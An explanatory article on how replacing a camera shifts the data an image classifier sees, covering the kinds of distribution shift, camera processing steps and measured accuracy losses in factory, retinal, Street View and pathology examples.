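# Image classifiers after a camera change: distribution shift in deployment, and whether interactive learning helps

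## What is distribution shift, and what kind does a new camera cause?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. Replacing the camera causes a shift because the pictures change while the objects and their correct labels stay the same. A classifier that made few mistakes on the old pictures may make many on the new ones.

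In a hypothetical factory that makes small metal parts, a camera above the conveyor photographs each part, and a classifier sorts the photographs into "sound" and "defective". After two years the camera breaks, its maker no longer sells that model, and the factory bolts a different one to the same bracket. The old camera's conditions are the source, and the new camera's are the target.

### Training, testing and the assumption behind the score

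To build the classifier, engineers collect photographs of parts and ask inspectors to label each one. The classifier contains many adjustable values called parameters. For each training picture, the program computes an output, and a loss function measures how poorly the output matches the inspector's label. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that this average is a substitute for what the engineers care about, which is the expected loss over every picture the camera could take. They use the substitute because nobody can collect all those pictures.

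A classifier can reach a low loss on its training pictures by memorising them, so engineers also check it on pictures held back from training. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual split into a training set for setting the parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress and catching memorisation, and a test set that isn't used until training is over. Test accuracy is the share of test pictures the classifier labels correctly. If the factory's classifier gets 980 out of 1,000 right, its test accuracy is 98%, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way.

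That margin holds only if later pictures come from the same distribution as the test pictures, where "distribution" means how often each combination of picture and label occurs. Developers mostly take this for granted. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional routine as training a model, freezing it, and expecting it to keep working. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery said of the assumption that training and test distributions match, "This is never true in the real world." One of her examples is an update to the cameras on Google's Street View cars. Pictures in use also arrive without correct labels, as Castro and colleagues point out, so accuracy can fall unnoticed, and the factory may first hear of it from a customer.

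A factory may also discover the shift by finding good parts among its scrap. According to *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*, a 2026 paper on inspecting circuit boards, a detector with strong detection scores can raise excessive false alarms on defect-free boards once their appearance changes.

### Confidence and entropy

Most classifiers give a probability to every label and then choose the largest. The probability of the chosen label is the classifier's confidence. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over all the labels:

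H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to label k. Suppose the factory's classifier gives "sound" 0.9 and "defective" 0.1. Its confidence is 0.9 and its entropy is 0.47 bits. At 0.6 and 0.4 the entropy rises to 0.97 bits, and at an even split it reaches 1 bit, the maximum for two labels.

Both numbers come from the classifier's output alone, so neither measures whether the answer is right. Beery shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels correctly with 91% confidence. A tiny, calculated change to the pixels, invisible to a person, can make the classifier mislabel the photograph, sometimes with higher confidence than before. The example shows that high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct label, although a new camera does not alter pixels in this deliberate way.

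### Covariate, label and concept shift

If x is a picture and y is its correct label, then p(x) is how often each picture turns up, p(y) is how common each label is, p(y|x) is how probable each label is for a given picture, and p(x|y) is how probable each picture is for a given label. The joint distribution p(x, y) factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

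In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (or "covariates"), p(x), changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, if the factory fits a brighter lamp beside the camera, the images get brighter, but a visible crack still means a defective part.

In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the appearance of images within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a worn tool doubles the share of cracked parts passing under an unchanged camera.

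In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. If a customer stops accepting light scratches, a photograph correctly labelled "sound" last month should be labelled "defective" today. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading*, grade flaws on semiconductor wafers as Acceptable, Marginal NG, NG or Gross NG, where NG stands for "not good". If a manager decides to ship the marginal wafers, the correct label for their images changes, although the images stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats this kind of threshold change as concept shift.

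The kinds matter because they call for different remedies. If source and target may differ in any way, there is no remedy. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat" while the pictures stay the same, so nothing in the pictures could reveal the swap. Under covariate shift, engineers can retrain on the old labelled pictures, weighting each one by p(x) in the target divided by p(x) in the source, and they need only unlabelled pictures from the new conditions to estimate that ratio. After a drastic concept shift, they have little choice but to collect new labels. So a factory that classifies its camera change as covariate shift may conclude that it doesn't need new labels from its inspectors. The distinction also matters for interactive learning, in which a model's own questions or actions affect what information it receives next,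 because asking a person helps most when the pictures alone cannot determine the answer.

### Is a camera change pure covariate shift?

Much of the literature classifies a camera change as covariate shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists different image acquisition devices as a common cause of covariate shift, and *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses the term for changes of scanner or scanning protocol. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) uses the phrase "sensor-level covariate shifts". The reasoning is that a new camera doesn't change the correct label, since a cracked part is cracked whichever camera photographs it.

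True, but that is a fact about the part, and p(y|x) is about the picture. Amos Storkey draws the distinction in a chapter of the 2009 volume that Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues edited, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Call the physical state of the part z. The camera turns z into a picture, x = f(z), and the correct label depends on z. Nobody observes z directly, so the best anyone can do with a picture is to average over the states that could have produced it:

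p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z) p(z|x), summed over all states z

A new camera changes f, the function that maps the scene z to the image x. The label y still depends on the scene in the same way, so p(y|z) stays the same, but p(z|x) can change, and then p(y|x) changes too. Storkey calls this domain shift and covers it in a separate section from covariate shift. Castro and colleagues call it acquisition shift and also distinguish it from a change in the patients themselves, which is their counterpart of covariate shift.

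Experiments rarely settle which kind of shift a new camera causes, because researchers often choose the kind of shift when they construct the data. For instance, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) creates covariate drift by blurring images, adding noise or shifting colours, and keeps the original labels. This treats p(y|x) as roughly stable without checking whether a blurred image still shows what the label depends on.

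#### When the new camera loses detail

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 parts have a hairline crack and the rest are sound. The old camera shows every crack, so a clean-looking picture always means a sound part. The new camera is too coarse to show any of them. All 1,000 parts now look clean, so the probability that a clean-looking part is defective has risen from 0 to 0.04. The most accurate classifier possible would call every part sound, which would give it 96% accuracy but miss every crack. No retraining on the new pictures could improve it.

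For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, varying the room lights and the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They call the results covariate shifts in their subtitle, but they also report that some of the photographs lost essential visual features and were impractical for prediction, and they note that the signal from the sensor limits what later processing can achieve. They changed the camera's settings rather than the camera, and the extreme settings are harsher than a factory would choose, so the dataset shows that this loss can happen but not how often it does.

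Discarding the same detail from the old pictures does not necessarily restore covariate shift. Suppose the factory blurs its old photographs to match the new camera, and meanwhile the share of cracked parts rises from 4% to 8%. At full sharpness, p(y|x) would be the same before and after, because the picture shows whether the part is cracked. In the blurred pictures, a clean-looking part has a 4% chance of being cracked before the rise and an 8% chance after it. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves more generally that, provided the target contains no inputs that were impossible in the source, covariate shift still holds after the inputs are simplified only if the simplified version keeps everything the full version revealed about the label. Label shift still holds after any such simplification. The difference matters in practice because developers routinely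 shrink photographs before feeding them to a classifier.

#### When the same pixel values mean different things

Many cameras apply gamma correction, a curve that brightens the darker tones, so pixel values are not proportional to brightness. In a simple version, a surface with relative brightness I, between 0 and 1, gets the pixel value 255 × I^(1/γ). If the old camera uses γ = 2.2 and the new one uses γ = 1.8, a pixel value of 123 corresponds to a brightness of 0.20 on the old camera and 0.27 on the new one. If the factory rejects parts as scorched when their surface is darker than 0.25, a uniform patch of 123s that used to indicate a defective part now indicates a sound one. This changes p(y|x), as in concept shift, even though the rejection rule is the same.

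Two cameras, however, will almost never produce exactly the same picture, because real photographs contain millions of pixels, and noise and sharpness differ from camera to camera. If no picture x occurs under both, then no picture has changed its label, and the covariate-shift condition is never violated. But the condition can't be confirmed, since, as *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2016) observes, nobody can establish that p(y|x) is the same in both domains when training and test inputs occupy different ones. The change can still technically be called covariate shift, but the reweighting that made the name attractive no longer works. A picture that had no chance of appearing in the source would need an infinite weight, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes. In practice, a classifier treats similar pictures alike even when they aren't identical, so a new photograph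 that closely resembles an old one of a scorched part will probably get the old answer.

A changed brightness curve can be repaired because the information is still in the picture. Storkey suggests estimating the correction that makes the pixel distributions of two cameras match. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) use "measurement shift" for changes, typically of the measuring system, that can be handled by recovering the visual features the model already used, without learning new ones. They distinguish this from concept shift and from cases where the model had relied on a shortcut that no longer works. A new camera with a different gamma fits their definition well, but the one that cannot capture hairline cracks does not, because the cracks are missing from its images.

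#### When other things change at the same time

Matching pixel distributions works only if both cameras photograph a similar mix of objects. If the factory bought its new camera to inspect a new product made from a darker alloy, the correction would brighten accurate pictures of dark metal.

Such coincidences are common, since organisations tend to replace equipment when something else is changing too. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical brain-tumour model trained on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different range of ages. Image quality changes, and so do the appearance of the brains and the frequency of each tumour type. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) reports a real case in skin photographs, where the technology, the population and the prevalence of disease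 all differed between its American data and its data from Australia and New Zealand. In solar-panel inspection, *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) reports that imaging devices, lighting, panel geometry and production processes vary together, and that new categories of defect keep appearing.

The wafer challenge run by Sun and colleagues is an example of such a mixture. Its training set has 1,492 images and its test set 2,323, with deliberate changes in lighting, wafer texture and defect size. The share of defect-free images is almost the same in both sets, at about 21%, so there is no label shift by that measure. But defective images average 2.2 marked flaws each in the training set and only 1.0 in the test set. A model may do badly on the test set because of the lighting, the texture or the different patterns of damage.

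The classifier's output alone may not be enough to identify the cause of a shift. If the factory's reject rate climbs from 2% to 6% in the week of the new camera, the camera may be making sound parts look defective, or the new alloy may really crack more often. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* makes the same point about hospitals, where a change in image characteristics and a change in disease frequency can alter a model's outputs in similar ways. It adds that simple corrections for a changed disease frequency assume that nothing else has shifted. A factory has an advantage over a hospital because it can more easily photograph the same subjects again. If the old camera still works, or the factory kept some parts whose old photographs are on file, an engineer can photograph the same parts with the new camera. Since the parts and their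 labels are identical, any difference between the pictures comes from the camera and its set-up.

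## What does a new camera change in the image?

A camera turns light into a file in a series of steps, and a replacement camera may do any of them differently. If the factory photographs one metal part with both cameras under the same lamp, the two files will differ because of the lens, the sensor, the exposure and the image signal processor (ISP), the chip or software that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps. Their order varies a little between makers, many of the algorithms are proprietary, and two makers who buy the same ISP can tune it to produce different-looking pictures.

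### Lens and sensor

Every lens design blurs fine detail in its own way, often by different amounts for red, green and blue light. A hairline crack that was one pixel wide through the old lens may spread over three pixels through the new one and look fainter. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) applied realistic lens blurs to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that some neural networks were more robust to them than others. Lenses also send more light to the middle of the sensor than to its edges. Makers measure this fall-off and program the camera to correct it, but any error in the correction leaves parts near the edge of the frame slightly too dark or too bright.

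The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, each under a red, green or blue filter. The filters' colours vary by make and model, so two different sensors give different readings for the same piece of copper. The ISP later multiplies the three colour readings by a 3×3 matrix to convert them to a standard colour space. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes this step as correcting systematic differences between the sensor's colour response and the desired colour space. The matrix can't correct all of these differences, because two surfaces that give different readings on one sensor may give identical readings on another, and no matrix can separate identical readings.

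Buying the same camera model again avoids most of these differences, but not all. In every sensor, some cells are slightly more sensitive than others, and forensic investigators use this fixed pattern to trace a photograph to a particular device. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones* (2026) presents evidence that the pattern survives the heavy processing in current phones. The pattern is faint, however, and may not alter a classifier's answers even if forensic software can detect it.

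### Exposure, gain and noise

Exposure is the amount of light the sensor collects, which depends on the lens opening (aperture) and the shutter time. Gain, which photographers set as the ISO number, multiplies the readings afterwards. Too much light fills the sensor's cells, so every surface brighter than the limit gets the same maximum reading. A scratch on a shiny part can disappear into a white patch, and later processing can't recover it.

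Too little light makes the picture noisy. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a cell collects N of them on average, the count typically varies by about √N. That variation is 1% of the count at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Delbracio and colleagues estimate that a phone's small aperture admits about a hundredth of the light that a typical large camera collects, which by this rule means about ten times the relative noise. Raising the gain brightens the picture but also amplifies the noise. If the factory's new camera has a much smaller sensor and lens, a smooth metal surface may come out speckled, and the speckles can look like pits.

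### From raw readings to a finished picture

Each cell records only one of the three colours, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. This is called demosaicing, and two-thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimated this way. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) notes that demosaicing algorithms use different strategies to reconstruct edges, textures and colours. Cracks are thin edges, so a new algorithm may change them more than it changes the plain metal around them.

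Demosaicing also spreads noise, because an error in one cell affects the estimates around it. Researchers often imitate a worse camera by adding random specks to finished photographs. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) object that a real camera may not be able to produce such pictures. They instead start from raw sensor readings and process each image with every combination of three demosaicing, two sharpening and two noise-reduction methods, which gives twelve versions. This isolates the effect of the ISP, but they acknowledge that it leaves out changes of lens and sensor.

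White balance compensates for the colour of the lamp. The ISP divides the red, green and blue readings by its estimate of the lamp's colour, so that grey surfaces look grey. If grey steel gives raw readings of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, dividing by 0.75, 1 and 0.50 gives 0.40 in every channel, a neutral grey. If the new camera's estimate for red is 0.85, the red value drops to 0.35 and the steel turns slightly blue-green. Many cameras estimate the lamp's colour from the picture, so a tray full of copper parts may shift the estimate.

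The tone curve then converts brightness into pixel values. It reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 levels to a smaller number, often 256. Camera makers also adjust the curve to please customers. According to Delbracio and colleagues, some makers sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

A small change in exposure can be enough to reverse a decision. Say the factory also makes a part with a dark coating, and a simple program rejects the part as burnt if the average pixel value in one patch is below 117. A sound coating has a relative brightness of 0.20. With the γ = 2.2 curve, its pixel value is:

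255 × 0.20^(1/2.2) ≈ 123

The new camera has the same curve but collects 20% less light, so it records a brightness of 0.16:

255 × 0.16^(1/2.2) ≈ 111

The program now rejects a good part. A 10% loss of light would have been enough to cause this, since a pixel value of 117 corresponds to a brightness of about 0.18. An engineer who knows the cause can easily fix it by multiplying every pixel value by 1.11, which with this curve restores the old picture, apart from rounding. A neural network combines many thousands of pixel values and has no single cutoff like this one, so engineers can't work out its sensitivity from the curve and have to measure it in experiments.

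Noise reduction and sharpening pull in opposite directions. Suppose five neighbouring pixels across a crack have the values 120, 120, 100, 120 and 120. A simple noise filter replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, which gives 120, 115, 110, 115 and 120. The crack is now wider and only 10 levels darker than the metal, down from 20. A common sharpening method, unsharp masking, takes the difference between the original and this smoothed copy and adds it to the original:

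sharpened = original + κ × (original − smoothed)

With κ = 1 the result is 120, 125, 90, 125 and 120, so the crack is 30 levels darker than the metal and has a bright line on either side. The same crack can therefore look faint or stark depending on how the maker tuned the ISP.

Finally, the camera compresses the file. The common JPEG format saves space by storing fine detail less precisely, so strong compression removes faint texture and can leave visible square blocks.

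A fixed lamp and bracket can't prevent any of this. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a study of using phones to measure the cloudiness of water, notes that pictures taken in a controlled enclosure still go through each phone's own processing. It also lists software updates among the possible causes of differences, so an update to a factory's existing camera could have some of the same effects as a new one.

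### Five phones, one classifier

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) measured how these differences affect a classifier. The team mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and three cheaper models) in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The phones photographed pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks on the screen from five angles, taking 68,125 photos in all. A single classifier, MobileNetV2, labelled every photo with fixed parameters.

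The classifier's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the images it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share "instability".

Average accuracy doesn't show how many objects a classifier gets right on one camera but wrong on the other, because gains and losses cancel. For example, out of 1,000 objects, a classifier might be right about 540 on both cameras, about 80 only on the first and about 70 only on the second. Its accuracy would be 62% on the first camera and 61% on the second. The one-point drop reflects the net loss of 10 objects (80 minus 70), but the result changed for 150 objects (80 plus 70), or 15%.

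The rate won't carry over to the factory. A classifier with 98% accuracy on both cameras makes 20 mistakes on each when both photograph the same 1,000 parts, so at most 40 parts can be classified correctly on one camera and incorrectly on the other. Those 40 could still matter a lot. If the 20 mistakes on the old camera were false alarms and the 20 on the new one are missed cracks, the factory has begun shipping cracked parts even though accuracy is still 98%.

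Cidon and colleagues looked for causes by varying one factor at a time. To test compression and image processing, they used raw photos from the Samsung and the iPhone. Because phones don't give access to their full ISPs, they used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, in place of the ISPs.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Phone (all five) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
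| JPEG quality (100, 85 and 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processing (ImageMagick and Photoshop) | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | not given | 0.64% |

For the last row, five other phones classified identical stored images. The small instability seems to have come from how the phones' software decoded JPEG files, because it disappeared with PNG files. The phones' processors were therefore not a noticeable cause.

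The rates for JPEG quality, file format and image processing add up to 31%, about twice the instability between the phones themselves, so these rows aren't shares of the total and don't show that image processing causes most of it. Many of the same images probably change label in each test because the classifier was unsure about them to begin with. Cidon and colleagues found that its confidence on unstable images was mostly low, whether it was right or wrong. They also photographed a water bottle twice with one phone, seconds apart and without touching it, and the label changed from "bubble" to "water bottle".

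Another of their results counts against blaming the ISP for nearly everything. When they converted raw photos from the Samsung and the iPhone with the same program, instability fell by an average of only 11.5%. They suggest that a phone's "raw" file may already have been partly processed. The lens, the sensor and ordinary noise would also produce the same result, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from this experiment.

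### Isolating exposure, framing and processing

ImageNet-ES tests exposure much more thoroughly. Baek and colleagues made this dataset by photographing a screen under varied light and camera settings. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was right on 86.3% of the original digital images but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. It averaged 50.2% over 27 manual settings and reached 80.1% with the best of them, although the researchers picked that setting after seeing the test results. DINOv2-g, a far larger pretrained model (one trained on broad data before anyone adapts it to a task), fell from 94.7% to 84.3% with automatic exposure. The photographs that worked best were sometimes so pale that a person would struggle to recognise the object, so an engineer can't choose good settings by eye.

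The comparison behind the fall from 86% to 32% includes the effects of the display, the lens and the cropping as well as exposure, because the originals were digital files and the rest were photographs of a screen.

*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, November 2026) made it clearer how much such details matter. It used 20 source images from a successor dataset that has printed pictures in place of the screen. That dataset was introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), which proposes letting the model choose the camera settings. Yuan and colleagues printed the 20 images again and photographed them in four ways, varying only the print size and the zoom and keeping the camera, lighting levels and manual settings the same. With automatic exposure, twelve classifier configurations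 averaged 54% accuracy on small prints and 61% when the camera zoomed in on them. On large prints they averaged 86%, or 88% with zoom. On the released photographs of the same 20 images, they averaged 28%.

Twenty images is a small sample, but a rise from 54% to 86% is hard to dismiss when only the print size changed. In the factory, a new lens that makes each part smaller in the frame could therefore do more harm than the new sensor.

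The gap between 28% and 54% is harder to explain, since the camera, the printing and the lighting all differed from the original set-up. Yuan and colleagues suggest metering, the camera's measurement of the scene's brightness, as one possible cause. If a small picture sits on a large white page, the camera may set its exposure for the page and leave the picture too dark. A factory camera with a wider view could underexpose its subject in the same way if it takes in more of a pale conveyor belt.

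*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) varied the ISP step by step, which none of these experiments did. It switched off individual steps in simulation for eight vision programs. Demosaicing and the tone curve mattered most, and colour correction hardly mattered. One classifier's error rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.2% when demosaicing and the tone curve were the only steps left. But the neural networks were retrained for each version of the pipeline, so the result shows which steps a network can learn to do without. The factory's network has already learned from pictures that went through all of the old camera's steps.

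*RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the factory's situation because it changes the image processing without retraining the models to match. It tests models that control simulated robots from camera pictures, varying exposure, noise, colour, tone curve and the number of brightness levels one at a time while keeping the scene the same. Exposure had the largest effect, with success staying high near the default setting and collapsing at the extremes. Reducing the number of brightness levels had the least effect. Colour also mattered, although it had hardly affected Buckler and colleagues' retrained networks, and one family of models did better with warm-toned pictures than with cool ones. The ranking of the factors depends partly on how far the researchers changed each one, because there is no common unit for comparing a change in exposure with a change in colour. A robot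 also acts on a long series of pictures, so its errors can build up in a way that a classifier's do not.

Much subtler differences also affect the output of pretrained models. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier given only those numbers could often predict how strongly the picture had been compressed or sharpened. For encoders trained on pictures with captions, its accuracy on both tasks could exceed 80%. Even with 95% of each picture masked, the classifier could identify the camera's maker from nine options more than 20% of the time for every encoder of this type, compared with 11% by chance.

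They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent phone and once with an older digital camera, and tested whether an encoder could match the two pictures. One encoder was nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the picture being matched. When they came from the same type, its success rate fell below 85%, because its encodings of some pictures of different things taken with the same type of camera were more similar than its encodings of two pictures of the same thing.

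Their classification results are more reassuring. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the training images had one kind of processing and the test images had another, which is roughly the factory's position. It fell much more when the processing was linked to the label, so that pictures from the wrong classes shared the test picture's processing and pictures from the right class did not. A factory could create such a link by accident. Defects are rare, so after the change its engineers may combine years of old-camera pictures of cracked parts with new-camera pictures of sound ones. A classifier trained on that mixture could score well by recognising the camera, and then pass cracked parts because the new camera took their pictures.

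## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on a new camera?

Published accuracy losses range from about one percentage point to more than forty. They vary partly with how different the two devices are and how fine a distinction the classifier has to make. Some of the variation also arises because, in most tests, the people or objects in the pictures changed along with the device.

The ideal test is to photograph the same objects with both devices without changing the classifier, as in the five-phone experiment. Most of the larger tests come from medicine, where a hospital may own several makes of scanner and a technician can scan the same glass slide on each.

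### A loss of forty points and a loss of one

The forty-point loss occurred with retinal scanners. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of two neural networks that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with reflected near-infrared light. The system recommends one of four levels of care, from urgent referral to observation only. A segmentation network first maps the tissue at each point of the scan, using 15 categories, and a classification network then chooses a referral from that map.

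The team trained the segmentation network on 877 scans from a Topcon scanner, with the tissue outlined by hand on about three slices of each. They trained the classification network on 14,884 scans with known correct referrals. The system made 55 mistakes on 997 further patients, an error rate of 5.5%, which was about the same as that of the two best retina specialists in the comparison.

They then tested it on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis, another make of scanner used at the same London hospital. The error rate rose to 46.6%. Tissue looks different in Spectralis scans, and the segmentation network marked retinal layers that did not exist. The system runs five copies of this network, and their maps differed strongly from one another on the new scans.

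Repairing it took a fair amount of human labelling, with people outlining the tissue on 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The team then retrained the segmentation network on the old and new scans together but left the classification network as it was, so the repair needed no new referral decisions. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 mistakes in 116 patients, which is too few patients to show that it was really lower than 5.5%.

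Harder cases probably explain very little of the loss, even though the Spectralis and Topcon patients were different people. Five retina specialists made only two to four mistakes each on the 116 Spectralis patients. They also had ordinary photographs of the retina and clinical notes, but the retrained system did as well from the scans alone, so the new scans still contained the information needed for the decision.

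The 46.6% figure is nevertheless close to a worst case, because De Fauw and colleagues chose the Spectralis partly for how much its scans differ from Topcon's. On a small set of 61 scans from a third make, a Zeiss Cirrus, the original system made ten mistakes (16.4%). Retraining with only six outlined Zeiss scans reduced that to six mistakes (9.8%).

The change of cameras on Google's Street View cars is at the other end of the range. Beery used the same kind of update as an example of distribution shift. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes StreetView StoreFronts, a set of cropped photographs of shops in 20 categories. The training set has 200,000 photographs taken with a newer camera system in 2019 in the United States, Canada and Mexico. One test set of 10,000 photographs matches those conditions, and four other test sets each change only one of the camera, the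 year or the country.

ResNet-50, the standard classifier that did badly on photographs of a screen, had an error rate of 27.2% on the matched photographs and 28.6% on those from the older camera. Using photographs from one year earlier raised the error rate almost as much, to 28.3%. Changing the country to France raised it to 56.7%.

With 10,000 photographs in each set, chance would typically shift the difference between two error rates by about 0.6 points, so the 1.4-point loss is small but probably real. Four versions of the network trained on artificially altered pictures lost between 0.7 and 1.4 points. The test goes from the new camera to the old one, the reverse of the factory's situation. The two sets also don't show the same shops photographed twice.

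Differences in the images and the tasks may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Basart and his collaborators found no obvious, consistent sign of which camera had taken a Street View picture, whereas anyone can see the difference between a Topcon scan and a Spectralis scan. A shop's type probably shows in large features such as its sign and window display, while the retinal system has to follow layers of tissue that are a few thousandths of a millimetre thick in places.

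### When the patients change along with the camera

Photographs of the back of the eye give results between these extremes. Doctors use them to screen for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), and clinics use different brands of camera. In *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out the camera brand for each picture in EyePACS, a large public collection that doctors have graded from 0 (no disease) to 4. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from brand A and tested it on pictures from brands A to E.

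Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements with the doctors more heavily than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of pictures that the doctors graded i and the classifier graded j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Grading a healthy eye as 4 counts as an error sixteen times as much as grading it as 1.

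The classifier scored 0.877 on brand A. On the other brands it scored 0.811 (C), 0.796 (E), 0.743 (B) and 0.737 (D).

The camera explains only part of that loss, because each brand's cameras were used on different patients, with a different mix of grades. Yang and colleagues also tested a second collection, from more than 20 Chinese hospitals, in which about 31% of the test pictures from the source brand show disease that needs a referral, against 65% of those from one of the target brands. This difference in the mix of grades is called label shift. It can lower kappa, which depends on the mix, even if the classifier recognises each grade as well as before.

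Yang and colleagues then left the classifier unchanged and trained a translation network to make pictures from a new brand look as though a brand A camera had taken them. For a new picture b, the network computes a correction G(b), and the classifier receives b + G(b).

Training this network requires pictures from both brands but no labels for the new ones. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell corrected pictures from genuine brand A pictures, and training adjusts the corrections until it no longer can. Further penalties keep the corrections modest. They apply when translating a picture to the other brand and back fails to restore the original, or when a picture already from brand A changes much.

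| Camera brand | No correction | Residual correction | Standard CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.782 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.852 | 0.790 |
| D | 0.737 | 0.781 | 0.754 |
| E | 0.796 | 0.804 | 0.729 |

Relative to the brand A score, the correction recovered about 62% of the loss for brand C, 31% for D, 10% for E and none for B. CycleGAN, the older method that Yang and colleagues built on, generates a whole new image. It did better on brand B, but its scores on brands C and E were lower than with no correction. Yang and colleagues argue that limiting the size of the correction helps keep the network from adding lesions that aren't there.

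A translation network might also remove real lesions. If the new brand's patients are sicker than the old brand's, the network can make the two sets of pictures look alike by erasing signs of disease. Training for each brand also took about 80 hours on four graphics processors.

The effect of the device is even harder to isolate in pathology. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and mount them on glass slides, which a scanner turns into digital images. Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, has become a common test of distribution shift. Researchers train a tumour classifier on slides from some of the hospitals and test it on slides from another. Hospitals prepare and stain tissue differently, so a loss of accuracy on Camelyon17 combines the effects of a new laboratory, new patients and sometimes a new scanner.

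Differences in staining can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy even when the type of scanner stays the same. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and similar growths on slides stained at one London hospital. They then tested them on slides from 74 institutions, scanned on the same type of device. A ResNet-50's average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 82% to 47%. A loss of accuracy between hospitals may therefore be due to staining rather than the scanner.

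Two older experiments came closer to isolating the slide scanner. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, used 200 breast tumours and four scanners to test a program that finds dividing cells. The measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of dividing cells the program found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of dividing cells it missed. The average score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. Some of this loss could come from differences between the tumours, because each scanner had digitised different ones, although Aubreville attributes it to the scanner alone.

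*Mind the Gap* (2022) found that training on images from several scanners did not fully remove the differences between scanners in how accurately models outlined tumours. All the models did worst on the same scanner, despite having trained on its images. We would expect this if that scanner captures less of the detail that matters, as with the coarse camera that can't show hairline cracks.

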